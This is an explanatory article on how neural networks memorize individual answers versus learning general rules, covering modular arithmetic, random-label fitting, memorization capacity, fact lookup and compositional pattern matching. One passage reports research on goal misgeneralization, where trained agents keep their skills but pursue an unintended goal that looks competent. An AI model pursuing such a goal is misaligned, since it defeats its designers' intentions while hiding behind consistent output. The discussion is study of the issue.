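# Stored answers and general rules in neural networks, and how each behaves on unseen inputs

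## Stored answers, rules and unseen inputs: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples, each an input paired with its correct output. Two networks can get every training example right and still work differently inside. One may store a separate answer for each example, while the other computes its answers with a rule that also applies to other inputs. People mostly use networks on inputs that weren't in training, so it matters which kind of solution training has produced.

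### Two functions that fit the same data

Addition modulo 5 is a simple example of the difference. The task uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and subtracts 5 from any total of 5 or more, so 3 + 4 gives 2. There are 25 possible pairs, counting (1, 2) and (2, 1) separately. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) uses three of these pairs as training data and compares a lookup table with the addition rule on a fourth.

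| Pair | In the training data? | Correct answer | Function that stores pairs | Function that adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | no | 1 | 0 (default) | 1 |

A network always produces some output, so the storing function needs a default for pairs outside its list, here 0. This default is correct for four of the 22 missing pairs, about as many as guessing would get right, while the adding function is correct for all 22.

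Training works by reducing the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network gets right. Both depend only on a function's outputs for the three training pairs. Each of the other 22 pairs could have any of five answers, so 5²² functions (about 2.4 quadrillion) fit the training data perfectly, and addition is just one of them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that any finite set of examples, however large, leaves room for functions that fit it perfectly and disagree elsewhere. Training accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a lookup table from a rule, and something else must determine which one a network learns.

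The usual check is to keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on those. Statistical learning theory has a precise version of what this held-out accuracy is meant to estimate. For a function *h*, the training error is the fraction of the training examples that *h* gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that *h* is wrong on a fresh example (*x*, *y*) from the distribution *D* that supplies the data:

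L(*h*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*.

Both functions in the table have a training error of zero. If *D* picks each of the 25 pairs equally often, the adding function also has a true risk of zero, but the storing function has a true risk of 18/25, or 0.72.

### The parts of a network

A network has layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

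Much of the research on stored answers and rules uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer turns each piece of its input (a word, a digit, a symbol) into a list of numbers and updates these lists in each layer. Attention heads in the layer carry information between positions in the sequence, and each head computes how much weight one position should give to each of the others. Another component then processes each position independently.

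The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A network for addition modulo 5 has five logits, and its output is the answer with the highest one. The loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit rises further above the others, so training can keep changing a network long after its training accuracy reaches 100%.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means disabling or overwriting part of the network and seeing what changes in the output. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located the components that the language model Llama3-8B uses for simple arithmetic. When they overwrote everything else with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

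### Unseen inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

The training distribution is the source of the training inputs. Standard theory assumes that new inputs come from the same source, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Held-out examples meet this assumption by design. If a researcher splits the 25 pairs at random, the pair (2, 4) may be unseen, but it is still in-distribution. In Zhao's terms, the held-out pairs are only missing entries in a finite table. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which named the delayed jump from poor to good held-out accuracy, compares such a task to solving a Sudoku.

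An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training distribution does not produce, but it need not look unusual. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) wrote out addition modulo 97 as text and trained a small transformer on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 96.8%. When filler text pushed the sums eight characters to the right, accuracy fell to 0.7%, compared with about 1% for blind guessing. Yudin then changed the training so that sums began anywhere between positions 10 and 70. Accuracy rose to 97% or more at every tested position from 16 onward, but at position 0, where the original network had scored 99%, the new one scored 5.7%. Whether an input is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the training set and has little to do with how hard the input is.

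An input can also be unseen when only its format is new. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It answered 92% correctly in the training format, as in 49+07. When each number had one more leading zero, as in 049+007, it answered 0.08% correctly, although all of those sums were in its training data.

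High held-out accuracy is thus weaker evidence than it looks, and Shintani gives a further reason for caution. A simple program can store only the single-column steps of addition, in which two digits and an incoming carry give one digit and an outgoing carry. It scores 100% on a held-out random fifth of the two-digit sums, because the other four fifths contain every step it needs. If the training data lack certain combinations of ones digits, it scores zero on sums with those combinations.

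Even the term "unseen" can mislead. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers to carry out chains of text operations, such as sorting letters and then extracting the vowels, and tested them on new chains. A new sequence of operations can still have the same overall effect as one from training. When the researchers removed this overlap, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers dropped to nearly zero. They argue that a test chain should count as unseen only if it requires new input-output behavior.

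### Networks that fit random labels

According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), classical theory suggested that once a model's capacity was large enough relative to its data set, it would mostly memorize its training data and its predictions on new data would get worse.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, published 2017), upset this view. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, which left no relation between picture and label to learn. An Inception-type image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 9.78% on test images, no better than chance. With the true labels and otherwise identical settings, the same network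 also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test images.

The two runs used the same architecture, number of parameters and training procedure, and differed only in their labels. Both networks therefore had the same capacity to memorize, but only one generalized, so that capacity cannot by itself explain a failure to generalize. The result also held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor.

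Zhang and colleagues also tested whether weight decay, a training penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, was limiting memorization. With the true labels, removing the penalty in the same setup barely changed test accuracy, from 86.03% to 85.75%. They concluded that such explicit measures may help but are "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization.

Researchers still disagree about what explains good generalization. A popular answer is that training favors the simplest function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that no comparable theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. This is a fair objection to a general explanation, but it leaves open whether a preference for some kind of simplicity can explain particular cases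 where researchers can inspect the competing solutions.

### From stored answers to general rules

Few trained networks are as clear-cut as the two functions in the table. It helps to distinguish four kinds of solution.

Stored answers form a lookup table, which links particular training inputs to their outputs and gives nothing reliable for other inputs. Some networks end up close to this. Power and colleagues trained transformers on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, and the networks effectively just memorized the training data. They did not generalize within their training budget, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table.

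A heuristic is a partial rule that gives the right answer, or narrows it down, for some inputs only. "If one number is 0, return the other" is a heuristic for addition modulo 5, and it gives the answer for only nine of the 25 possible pairs. Other heuristics only narrow down the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found a component in Llama3-8B that raises the logits of all answers between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Many such heuristics together can single out one number.

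Pattern matching means generalizing by swapping fragments of the input that behaved identically in the training data. For example, in sums of three numbers modulo 5, if 1 + 3 + 0 and 2 + 2 + 0 both gave 4 in training, a learner can treat "1 + 3" and "2 + 2" as interchangeable. If it has also seen that 1 + 3 + 4 gives 3, it can correctly answer 2 + 2 + 4, even if that sum was not in the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching this way in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, and call the set of inputs that these swaps can reach the coverage. They count the use of commutativity (*a* + *b* always equals *b* + *a*) as a different mechanism, because that property holds for every input, not only those in the data.

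A general rule is one computation that applies to every input, seen or unseen.

A single network can use both stored answers and general rules. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines networks that add correctly in general but also reproduce individual wrong sums from their training data, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true total is 7564). Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they randomized only some of the labels. Their networks learned whatever signal remained and fitted the rest by brute force. The question for a given network is therefore often which inputs it handles with stored answers and which with a general rule.

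### Having no rule and having the wrong rule

A general rule is not necessarily the intended one. The function *a*² + 2*a* + *b* + 3, again modulo 5, returns 3 for (1, 2), 0 for (1, 4) and 2 for (3, 4), so it fits the training data from the table as well as addition does. It is also general, since the same computation applies to all 25 pairs. But it returns 0 for (2, 4), where addition gives 1, and it agrees with addition only when *a* is 1 or 3.

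Trained networks can also behave as if they had learned different rules from the same data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string failed on both counts. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, which fits a counting rule, while another mostly rejected them, which fits a nesting rule. A small third group judged strings by the first bracket alone. Counting and nesting both fit the training data, so counting is wrong only if the designers intended nesting.

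The same distinction appears in work on agents that learn from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents that stop acting usefully outside their training distribution from agents that keep their skills but pursue a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the second failure can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, because a different goal may have led to equally good performance in training.

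More varied data or a better architecture may help a network that has no rule for unfamiliar inputs. But when an agent has the wrong goal, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that measures that normally improve generalization may do nothing, or may do harm by making the agent better at pursuing that goal. A wrong rule can also be harder to notice than a missing one, because its outputs are consistent and may look like competent work.

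## How a network stores individual answers, and how much it can hold

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit labels that follow no pattern, but their experiment did not reach the limit of what a network can store. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, and naming one of ten equally likely categories takes about 3.3 bits. Their network therefore stored about 166,000 bits in 1.6 million parameters, about a tenth of a bit per parameter. Researchers find the limit by adding random data until the network cannot fit any more.

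### Counting stored bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of *V* equally likely labels takes log₂ *V* bits. A trained network gives the correct label some probability *p*, and anyone who has the network needs only −log₂ *p* more bits to name that label. The difference is the amount that the network holds about the example:

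stored bits = log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*.

With 115 possible labels, a network scores 6.85 bits on an example if it is certain of the correct label, 5.85 bits if it gives that label a probability of one half, and zero if it guesses uniformly. The total is the sum of these scores over all training examples. If the labels are random, no rule can predict them, so the whole total must come from storage.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied this idea to transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the networks on sequences of 64 random tokens (the units in which a language model reads and writes text). Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a whole sequence carried 704. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits stored rose and then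 levelled off. They took this plateau, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,700 of these sequences.

Each parameter in these networks was a 16-bit number, so most of its bits were not used for storage. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that would store the most.

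Counting bits also avoids a problem with testing whether a model can reproduce its training data. A model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have stored the number or calculated it. Morris and colleagues tested models trained on deduplicated real text by giving them the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether they produced the rest. With a large enough training set, the success rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on passages the models had never seen. The successes on training passages therefore came from generalization. For real text, the researchers count only the bits by which a model improves on the predictions of a reference model trained on much more text.

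*Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* (Song and Ye, 2026) repeated the random-data measurement on much smaller two-layer transformers. Each input was four random tokens, and the network had to learn one random label for it. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at about 2.16 bits per parameter.

Neither paper tests why the two figures differ, though the set-ups suggest some reasons. Each sequence in the larger study supplied 704 bits to store, compared with fewer than seven for each input in the smaller one. The small networks may therefore have used more of their parameters just to tell inputs apart, which this measure doesn't count. Song and Ye also trained with strong weight decay and stopped a run when its training loss stalled. They define capacity for an architecture together with its training procedure,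 and the gap between the two results is a good reason to do so. Bits per parameter is useful for comparing networks trained in the same way, but it isn't the same for all networks.

### How large a network needs to be to store a table

A capacity figure lets us estimate how many parameters a network needs to store a given set of answers. Song and Ye mostly studied division modulo a prime number, where *a*/*b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. For example, 3/2 is 4 modulo 5, because 2 × 4 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 3.

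For the prime 113, *a* can take 113 values and *b* can take 112, since division by zero has no answer. That makes 12,656 pairs, and half of them go into the training set:

- The training set has 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 labels.
- The network chooses among 115 outputs (the 113 numbers and the symbols for division and equality), so a label takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits.
- The whole set takes 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits.
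- At 2.16 bits per parameter, a network needs about 20,000 parameters to store it.

This estimate treats the labels as random, but division determines them, so a network that learned to divide could produce all of them without storing any. Song and Ye found that, for several primes including 113, the smallest networks with near-perfect accuracy on both training and held-out pairs had slightly fewer parameters than this kind of estimate requires. They conclude that training had found a solution more compact than the table.

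That conclusion depends on the capacity figure. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 12,000 parameters could hold the table, so the networks might have had room for it. Their accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence, because a table could not produce it.

The estimate also cannot predict what a larger network will do. Song and Ye's networks often had more than enough capacity to store the table but still generalized immediately, because which solution training finds first depends on how quickly it can reach each one, as a later section explains.

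### Looking up facts that follow no rule

Capacity measurements show how much a network stores, but not how it stores it. In a 2023 series of posts called "Fact Finding", the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls the sports played by 1,500 athletes. Using ablation, they traced the lookup to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons (a neuron is a single unit that outputs one number). These layers reliably produced the sport when given an athlete's name, but the team could not explain how.

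In the fourth post they argue that a full explanation may not exist. They distinguish features that describe a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan", from features that many examples share, such as "first name is George". An explanation of a circuit usually breaks a computation into steps, each of which works out a shared feature that helps with the answer. A pure lookup task has no such features. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help work out Donovan Mitchell's team. The intermediate results can then only be arbitrary mixtures of facts about individual examples, or shared features that are irrelevant to the answer.

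The team offers one description that always works. It treats each neuron as a lookup table, which might list 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. The network's output is a sum of many such tables, and training has adjusted them so that the sum is high for the right sport and low for the wrong ones. This description is exact, but it is no shorter than the list of athletes and sports.

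The same description fits a network that has learned a rule, as long as the set of inputs is finite, but some of its neurons also have a shorter description. For example, if a neuron in an image classifier responds strongly to every picture with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a left edge" is a much better summary than a list of pictures.

The argument holds almost by definition for pure lookup, so its practical importance depends on how many tasks are pure lookup. The team accepts that many are not. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" most of the time and store exceptions such as "children". Even matching athletes to their sports is not pure lookup, because a surname alone allows somewhat better guesses than chance. When a task has a partial rule, the intermediate steps may have a meaning that researchers can find.

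### Storing exceptions to a rule

*Reason to Rote* studies a network whose stored answers contradict a rule it has also learned. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers corrupted. Every digit of a corrupted answer differed from the correct one, so addition could not produce any part of it. They focused on the first digit of the answer.

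The network learned to add before it learned the exceptions. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although the training data paired them only with wrong answers. After step 5,000, it began to give those wrong answers instead.

After the network had memorized the errors, it still did the addition before producing the wrong answer. To see intermediate results, the researchers fed each layer's output directly into the final step that produces logits. After the third layer, this gave the correct digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorized wrong digit for about a tenth. After the fourth and last layer, it gave the wrong digit for nearly all of them.

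A second task tested whether the stored answers depended on these computations. The questions had two steps, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and some had wrong answers in training. When the researchers removed the mentor from the network's intermediate results, the memorized wrong answers became much less likely. This would not happen in a plain lookup table, which would link the whole question to its answer without using the mentor's identity. The effect was milder than it was for correct answers to new questions, which suggests that the stored answers also drew on other parts of the input.

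In the addition network, the researchers could see the change in single neurons. One neuron was active when a sum fell between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its output for 3536 + 4028, which equals 7,564, was 2.07 before the network memorized the wrong answer and 0.18 afterward, while its general pattern changed little. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier outputs in the upper layers, most of the memorized errors went away and addition still worked.

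This network stored individual answers as small local corrections to a general computation, whereas in the athlete example there was hardly any general computation to correct. The result comes from small networks trained from scratch with few wrong labels (2%, 5% and 10% gave similar results), and the researchers expect generalization to collapse at much higher rates. Still, it shows that a network can contain a working rule and give a different answer from the rule's.

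### Lookup tables in layers

The findings so far are consistent with a division in which lookup tables store answers and other computations generalize. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) tested this division by building networks entirely out of lookup tables. Chatterjee arranged many tables in layers and indexed each one by only a small part of the previous layer's output, instead of indexing a single table by the whole input.

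The restriction helps because a table that reads eight yes-or-no values has only 256 entries, so a new picture will usually match an entry that training pictures have already filled. On several tasks made from CIFAR10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these networks scored well above chance and closer to standard learning methods. *Learning and Memorization* also reports that adding layers improved performance and that the same kind of network could memorize random data.

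A system made up only of stored entries can therefore give useful answers for new inputs. This depends on whether each entry applies to one complete input, as a stored answer does, or to a fragment that many inputs share, like the single-column steps in Shintani's addition program.

### Rules and facts in one predictor

Language models need both general rules and stored answers, since they have to apply grammar to new sentences and also recall facts such as the capital of France. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a problem simple enough to let us calculate when a single predictor can do both.

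Every input is a list of *d* random numbers, and every label is +1 or −1. For most training examples, a fixed rule sets the label. It multiplies each number in the input by a hidden weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. This is the teacher rule. The remaining examples, a fraction ε of the total, get a label by coin flip, and these are the facts. Nothing in the data marks which examples are which. Farné and colleagues then measure two errors:

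- The memorization error is the share of the facts in the training set that the trained predictor gets wrong.
- The generalization error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher rule on a new input.

A predictor that had learned the teacher rule perfectly would still have a memorization error of one half, because the facts' labels are coin flips unrelated to the rule. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from mislabelled examples. The setup differs from standard work on noisy data only in that the scoring also rewards recall of the random labels.

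The simplest predictor has the same form as the teacher rule, with one weight per input number. Changing the strength of a penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay, trades error on the stored answers against error on unseen inputs, but no strength makes both reasonably low. Predictors with many more weights than input numbers do much better, and both errors fall as the number of weights grows.

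Farné and colleagues analyze the limit of very many weights using kernel methods. A kernel *K* is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs. The predictor compares an input *x* with every training input *x*ᵢ, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

The sign of *f*(*x*) is the predicted label. When *d* is large, two different random inputs have almost no overlap, so their normalized overlap ρ is close to 0, while the overlap of an input with itself is about 1. As a result, only two properties of the kernel matter, and a simple formula can stand in for a whole class of kernels:

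*K* = *A*ρ + *B*ρ².

On a new input, every ρ is tiny and ρ² is far smaller, so the *B* term contributes almost nothing. The *A* terms add up to a weighted sum of the input's numbers, which is the form of the teacher rule. On a training input, comparing the input with itself gives ρ = 1, which adds *Bw*ᵢ to the output. This changes the answer for that input and leaves new inputs almost unaffected. *A* therefore provides capacity for the rule and *B* for facts.

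As the penalty approaches zero, any kernel with *B* above zero stores every fact. How well it learns the rule at the same time depends on the ratio *B*/*A*. If training minimizes the squared difference between *f*(*x*) and the label, the best ratio is

*B*/*A* = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This is about 0.94 when a tenth of the examples are facts and about 1.45 when a fifth are, so a larger share of facts requires a larger *B*.

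| Ratio *B*/*A* | Penalty near zero | Penalty chosen for the lowest generalization error |
|---|---|---|
| Below the best value | Stores all facts, learns the rule less well | Learns the rule as well as possible, loses some facts |
| At the best value | Stores all facts, learns the rule as well as possible | The same, since the best penalty is near zero |
| Above the best value | Stores all facts, learns the rule less well | The same, since the best penalty is near zero |

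"As well as possible" here means as well as any of these kernels can do with this loss. With a tenth of the examples as facts and about 2.2 examples per input number, their lowest generalization error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the theoretical optimum. Two common kernels fall below the best ratio in this case. The error-function kernel has a ratio of about 0.09, and the kernel based on the standard ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a ratio of about 0.36. This fits the finding that the ReLU kernel is much better at combining the two jobs.

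With the hinge loss, another common training loss, a kernel predictor that learns the rule as well as it can always fails to store some facts. With squared loss, the generalization error eventually falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whatever the kernel, so halving it takes four times as much data. The theoretical optimum for learning the rule alone needs only twice as much. Storing the facts does not cause this slower rate, since the leading term of the error is the same whatever the penalty. With enough data, a kernel predictor can store every fact and still learn the rule almost as well as it would otherwise.

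### Testing the trade-off on pictures

Random numbers and a linear rule are unrealistic, so Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR10 images. They labeled cats +1 and dogs −1, which gave the network a rule to learn. Automobiles, which made up a fifth of the training set, had random labels of +1 or −1 and served as the facts to memorize. They measured generalization on new pictures of cats and dogs, and memorization on the training automobiles.

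Kernel methods showed much the same trade-off as in the theory. The kernel setting that generalized best when the predictor had to store all the facts differed from the one that generalized best overall.

The researchers then trained image networks without weight decay on 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 of automobiles with random labels. After training, they refitted only the final layer, using penalties of different strengths. This showed how much the earlier layers' features limited the two jobs.

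With random, untrained features, the final layer that did best on new pictures of cats and dogs got many of the automobiles wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both results but did not remove the trade-off. In a four-layer network with a similar number of parameters, the final layer that did best on new pictures also gave the stored label for all 1,228 automobiles.

A network that learns its own features can therefore store both a rule and many arbitrary facts without sacrificing either. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth is the cause, and their theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features. The picture task is also easier in one respect, because automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs and a network can separate the facts from the rule by appearance. In the theoretical model, the facts look like every other input.

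## Generalizing by swapping interchangeable parts

Like Chatterjee's networks of lookup tables, pattern matching relies on fragments that many inputs share. Chang and colleagues defined it precisely enough to work out, before training a network, which unseen inputs pattern matching can reach by swapping these fragments.

### When two fragments are interchangeable

Their simplest task takes three tokens and has two steps. The first step, *f*₁, turns the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and the second step, *f*₂, combines this value with the third token:

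answer = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃).

The training data contain only inputs and answers, not the intermediate value. But two opening pairs with the same intermediate value give the same answer whenever the same third token follows, and a network can learn this pattern.

The rest of the input is a fragment's context. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if they meet two conditions:

- The training data contain both fragments in at least *k* shared contexts.
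- The fragments give the same answer in every context they share.

The number *k* sets how much evidence a swap requires. One shared context is weak evidence, because unrelated fragments can agree by chance. With 50 equally likely answers, two unrelated fragments agree in one context about once in 50 cases and in two contexts about once in 2,500.

These equivalences define a substitution graph with a point for every possible input. A line joins two inputs if swapping functionally equivalent fragments turns one into the other. Coverage consists of the training inputs and every input that a chain of lines connects to one of them.

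A task with four tokens, A to D, shows how this works. Suppose that the opening pairs AB, CA and BB all have the same intermediate value. This value gives B if the third token is A, and A if it is B. It gives C with C, and D with D. The training set has six inputs:

| Input | In the training data? | Correct answer | In coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | yes | B | yes |
| CAA | yes | B | yes |
| ABB | yes | A | yes |
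| CAB | yes | A | yes |
| ABC | yes | C | yes |
| BBD | yes | D | yes |
| CAC | no | C | yes |
| BBA | no | B | no |

AB and CA share two contexts, a final A and a final B, and have the same answer in each, so they are functionally equivalent for *k* = 2. Replacing CA with AB turns the unseen input CAC into ABC, which is in the training data with the answer C.

No swap supported by the training data leads to BBA. BB appears only before D, and no other training input ends in D, so the data provide no evidence that BB behaves like AB. The training data do use both steps that BBA needs. BBD uses the first step on BB, and ABA uses the second step on the same intermediate value and a final A. BBA would therefore be in-distribution by the usual standard, so coverage is a stricter condition.

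### Accuracy and the amount of evidence

To test whether networks follow these limits, Chang and colleagues filled in both steps at random for a set of 50 tokens, so that a network had no property such as commutativity to use. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 96 million parameters on 10,000 examples, then tested it on steps that had all occurred in training, but in new combinations.

Even 5,000 examples would have put every one of these test inputs in coverage at *k* = 1, but in practice one shared context was not enough. Accuracy rose strongly with the largest *k* at which an input was still in coverage. Even after 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy was still lower on inputs with little evidence.

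Accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at chance level, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because each of these inputs needed at least one step that never occurred in training. The steps were random, so no method could have worked out the missing one. The rise in accuracy with *k* is better evidence, since a network that had fully learned both steps would have answered all the covered inputs equally well.

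The network's internal vectors followed the same pattern. After the third layer, the vectors at the second token's position clustered by the opening pair's intermediate value. These clusters were tighter for inputs with a higher *k* and absent for inputs outside coverage. Replacing internal vectors with ones from an input that had a different intermediate value showed that the clustered vectors had a causal effect on the answer.

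The clusters did not resemble the vectors the network uses for its output tokens, so the logit lens, which *Reason to Rote* used to read intermediate results, would have missed them. The logit lens could read the intermediate values in a variant where both steps were the same function and the training data also included examples of the first step alone. A network may therefore be computing an intermediate result even when the logit lens doesn't find one.

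### How much data full coverage takes

A rough calculation gives the number of training examples needed to cover every new combination in the two-step task. With *n* tokens, there are *n*³ possible inputs and *n*² opening pairs, and about *n* of these pairs share each intermediate value.

- With *N* training examples, a particular input is in the training set with probability of about *p* = *N*/*n*³.
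- Two opening pairs share a context if both appear before the same third token. There are *n* third tokens, so the pairs share about *np*² contexts on average.
- When this average is small, the chance of at least *k* shared contexts is roughly (*np*²)^*k*.
- Each opening pair has about *n* possible partners and needs at least one equivalence, so *n*(*np*²)^*k* must be about 1 or more.
- Solving for *p* and multiplying by *n*³ gives *N* ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*).

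Chang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, this many examples is enough when *n* is large. They also prove that, for *k* of 2 or more, some two-step tasks need at least this many. The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as *k* grows.

They then measured how much data real networks needed with 50 to 200 tokens. A training set counted as large enough if the network reached 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 epochs of reaching 99% in training. The exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data. This matches a *k* of about 2, although the gradual rise in accuracy suggests that networks have no sharp threshold.

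Model size made little difference. The exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. Mamba, a different architecture, also had an exponent within the predicted range, and cutting weight decay to a tenth had no significant effect. For this kind of task, a larger network therefore does not make up for a lack of data. Tasks with three steps needed even more data, with an exponent of about 2.6.

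### When one token acts through two paths

Pattern matching has more trouble when a token affects the answer in two ways. Chang and colleagues changed the task so that the second token, which already entered the first step, also entered the second step directly. They call the resulting problem path ambiguity.

In the four-token example, AB and CA would no longer be interchangeable. They have the same intermediate value, but their second tokens differ, and the second token now also affects the second step. AB and BB could still be interchangeable, because both end in B. A learner that relies on swaps therefore needs separate evidence for each second token, so the same amount of data covers fewer inputs.

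With 50 tokens, networks mastered the original task once they had about 20,000 examples. They did not master the changed task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, and a network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. One network did reach 96% after 36,000 epochs, but its internal vectors clustered by the intermediate value and the second token together. It had learned a separate solution for each second token instead of a single representation of the intermediate value.

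Training networks to write the intermediate values before the answer, often called chain of thought, solves only part of the problem. It lowered the exponent for the three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then needed data at nearly the same rate, probably because writing out each value turns a long task into a series of single steps. On the task with two paths, accuracy improved but fell short of the perfect score that networks reached on the original task under the same conditions. The internal vectors also still depended partly on the second token.

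Pruthi and colleagues found similar benefits and limits with chains of operations. Unlike networks trained only on final answers, those that wrote out every intermediate result were nearly perfect on chains of the same length as in training, even when a chain's overall effect was new. Writing out the steps helped the networks reuse operations, but not equally well in every position. Their accuracy fell as test chains put operations in positions where those operations had rarely appeared in training.

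### Two other ways to generalize

Coverage limits only what a network can do by swapping fragments. Chang and colleagues name two other mechanisms that could take it further.

A network can generalize by using general properties such as commutativity or irrelevance, where one part of the input never affects the answer. A network that ignores an irrelevant token can handle unseen values of that token. A network without the right property may fail on questions that look trivial to people. For instance, language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Chang and colleagues point out that the original statements contain no evidence of equivalence that pattern matching could use to produce the reverse.

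The other mechanism is reusing one operation in several places. In the random tasks, the two steps were different functions, so learning one didn't help with the other. But the same fact can serve as the first or second step of a question. A network that looks up facts the same way at both steps could combine facts it has only seen separately.

### Combining two facts without writing the first answer

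Two-step questions about facts are a good test of reuse. Suppose a network has learned that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol. To answer "Who is the wife of Alice's son?" directly, it has to find Bob internally and then look up his wife. Bob is called the bridge entity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. They also gave it 273,600 two-step questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of these questions. The network saw those facts only on their own. Its results on new two-step questions depended on which fact it had never used in combination:

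| First fact | Second fact | Result of the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| used in two-step training questions | used in two-step training questions | perfect accuracy after long training |
| seen only on its own | used in two-step training questions | partial improvement, later in training |
| used in two-step training questions | seen only on its own | near chance throughout |
| seen only on its own | seen only on its own | near chance throughout |

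Coverage applies only loosely here, because Chang and colleagues define it for inputs of one fixed length, and this data mixes single facts with two-step questions. Pattern matching may still explain the improvement when only the first fact did not appear in any two-step training question. Single facts show that "Alice's son" and, for example, "Dana's brother" both lead to Bob, so the network can treat the two phrases as interchangeable. But if no two-step training question used the fact about Bob's wife, the network has no question in which to make the swap.

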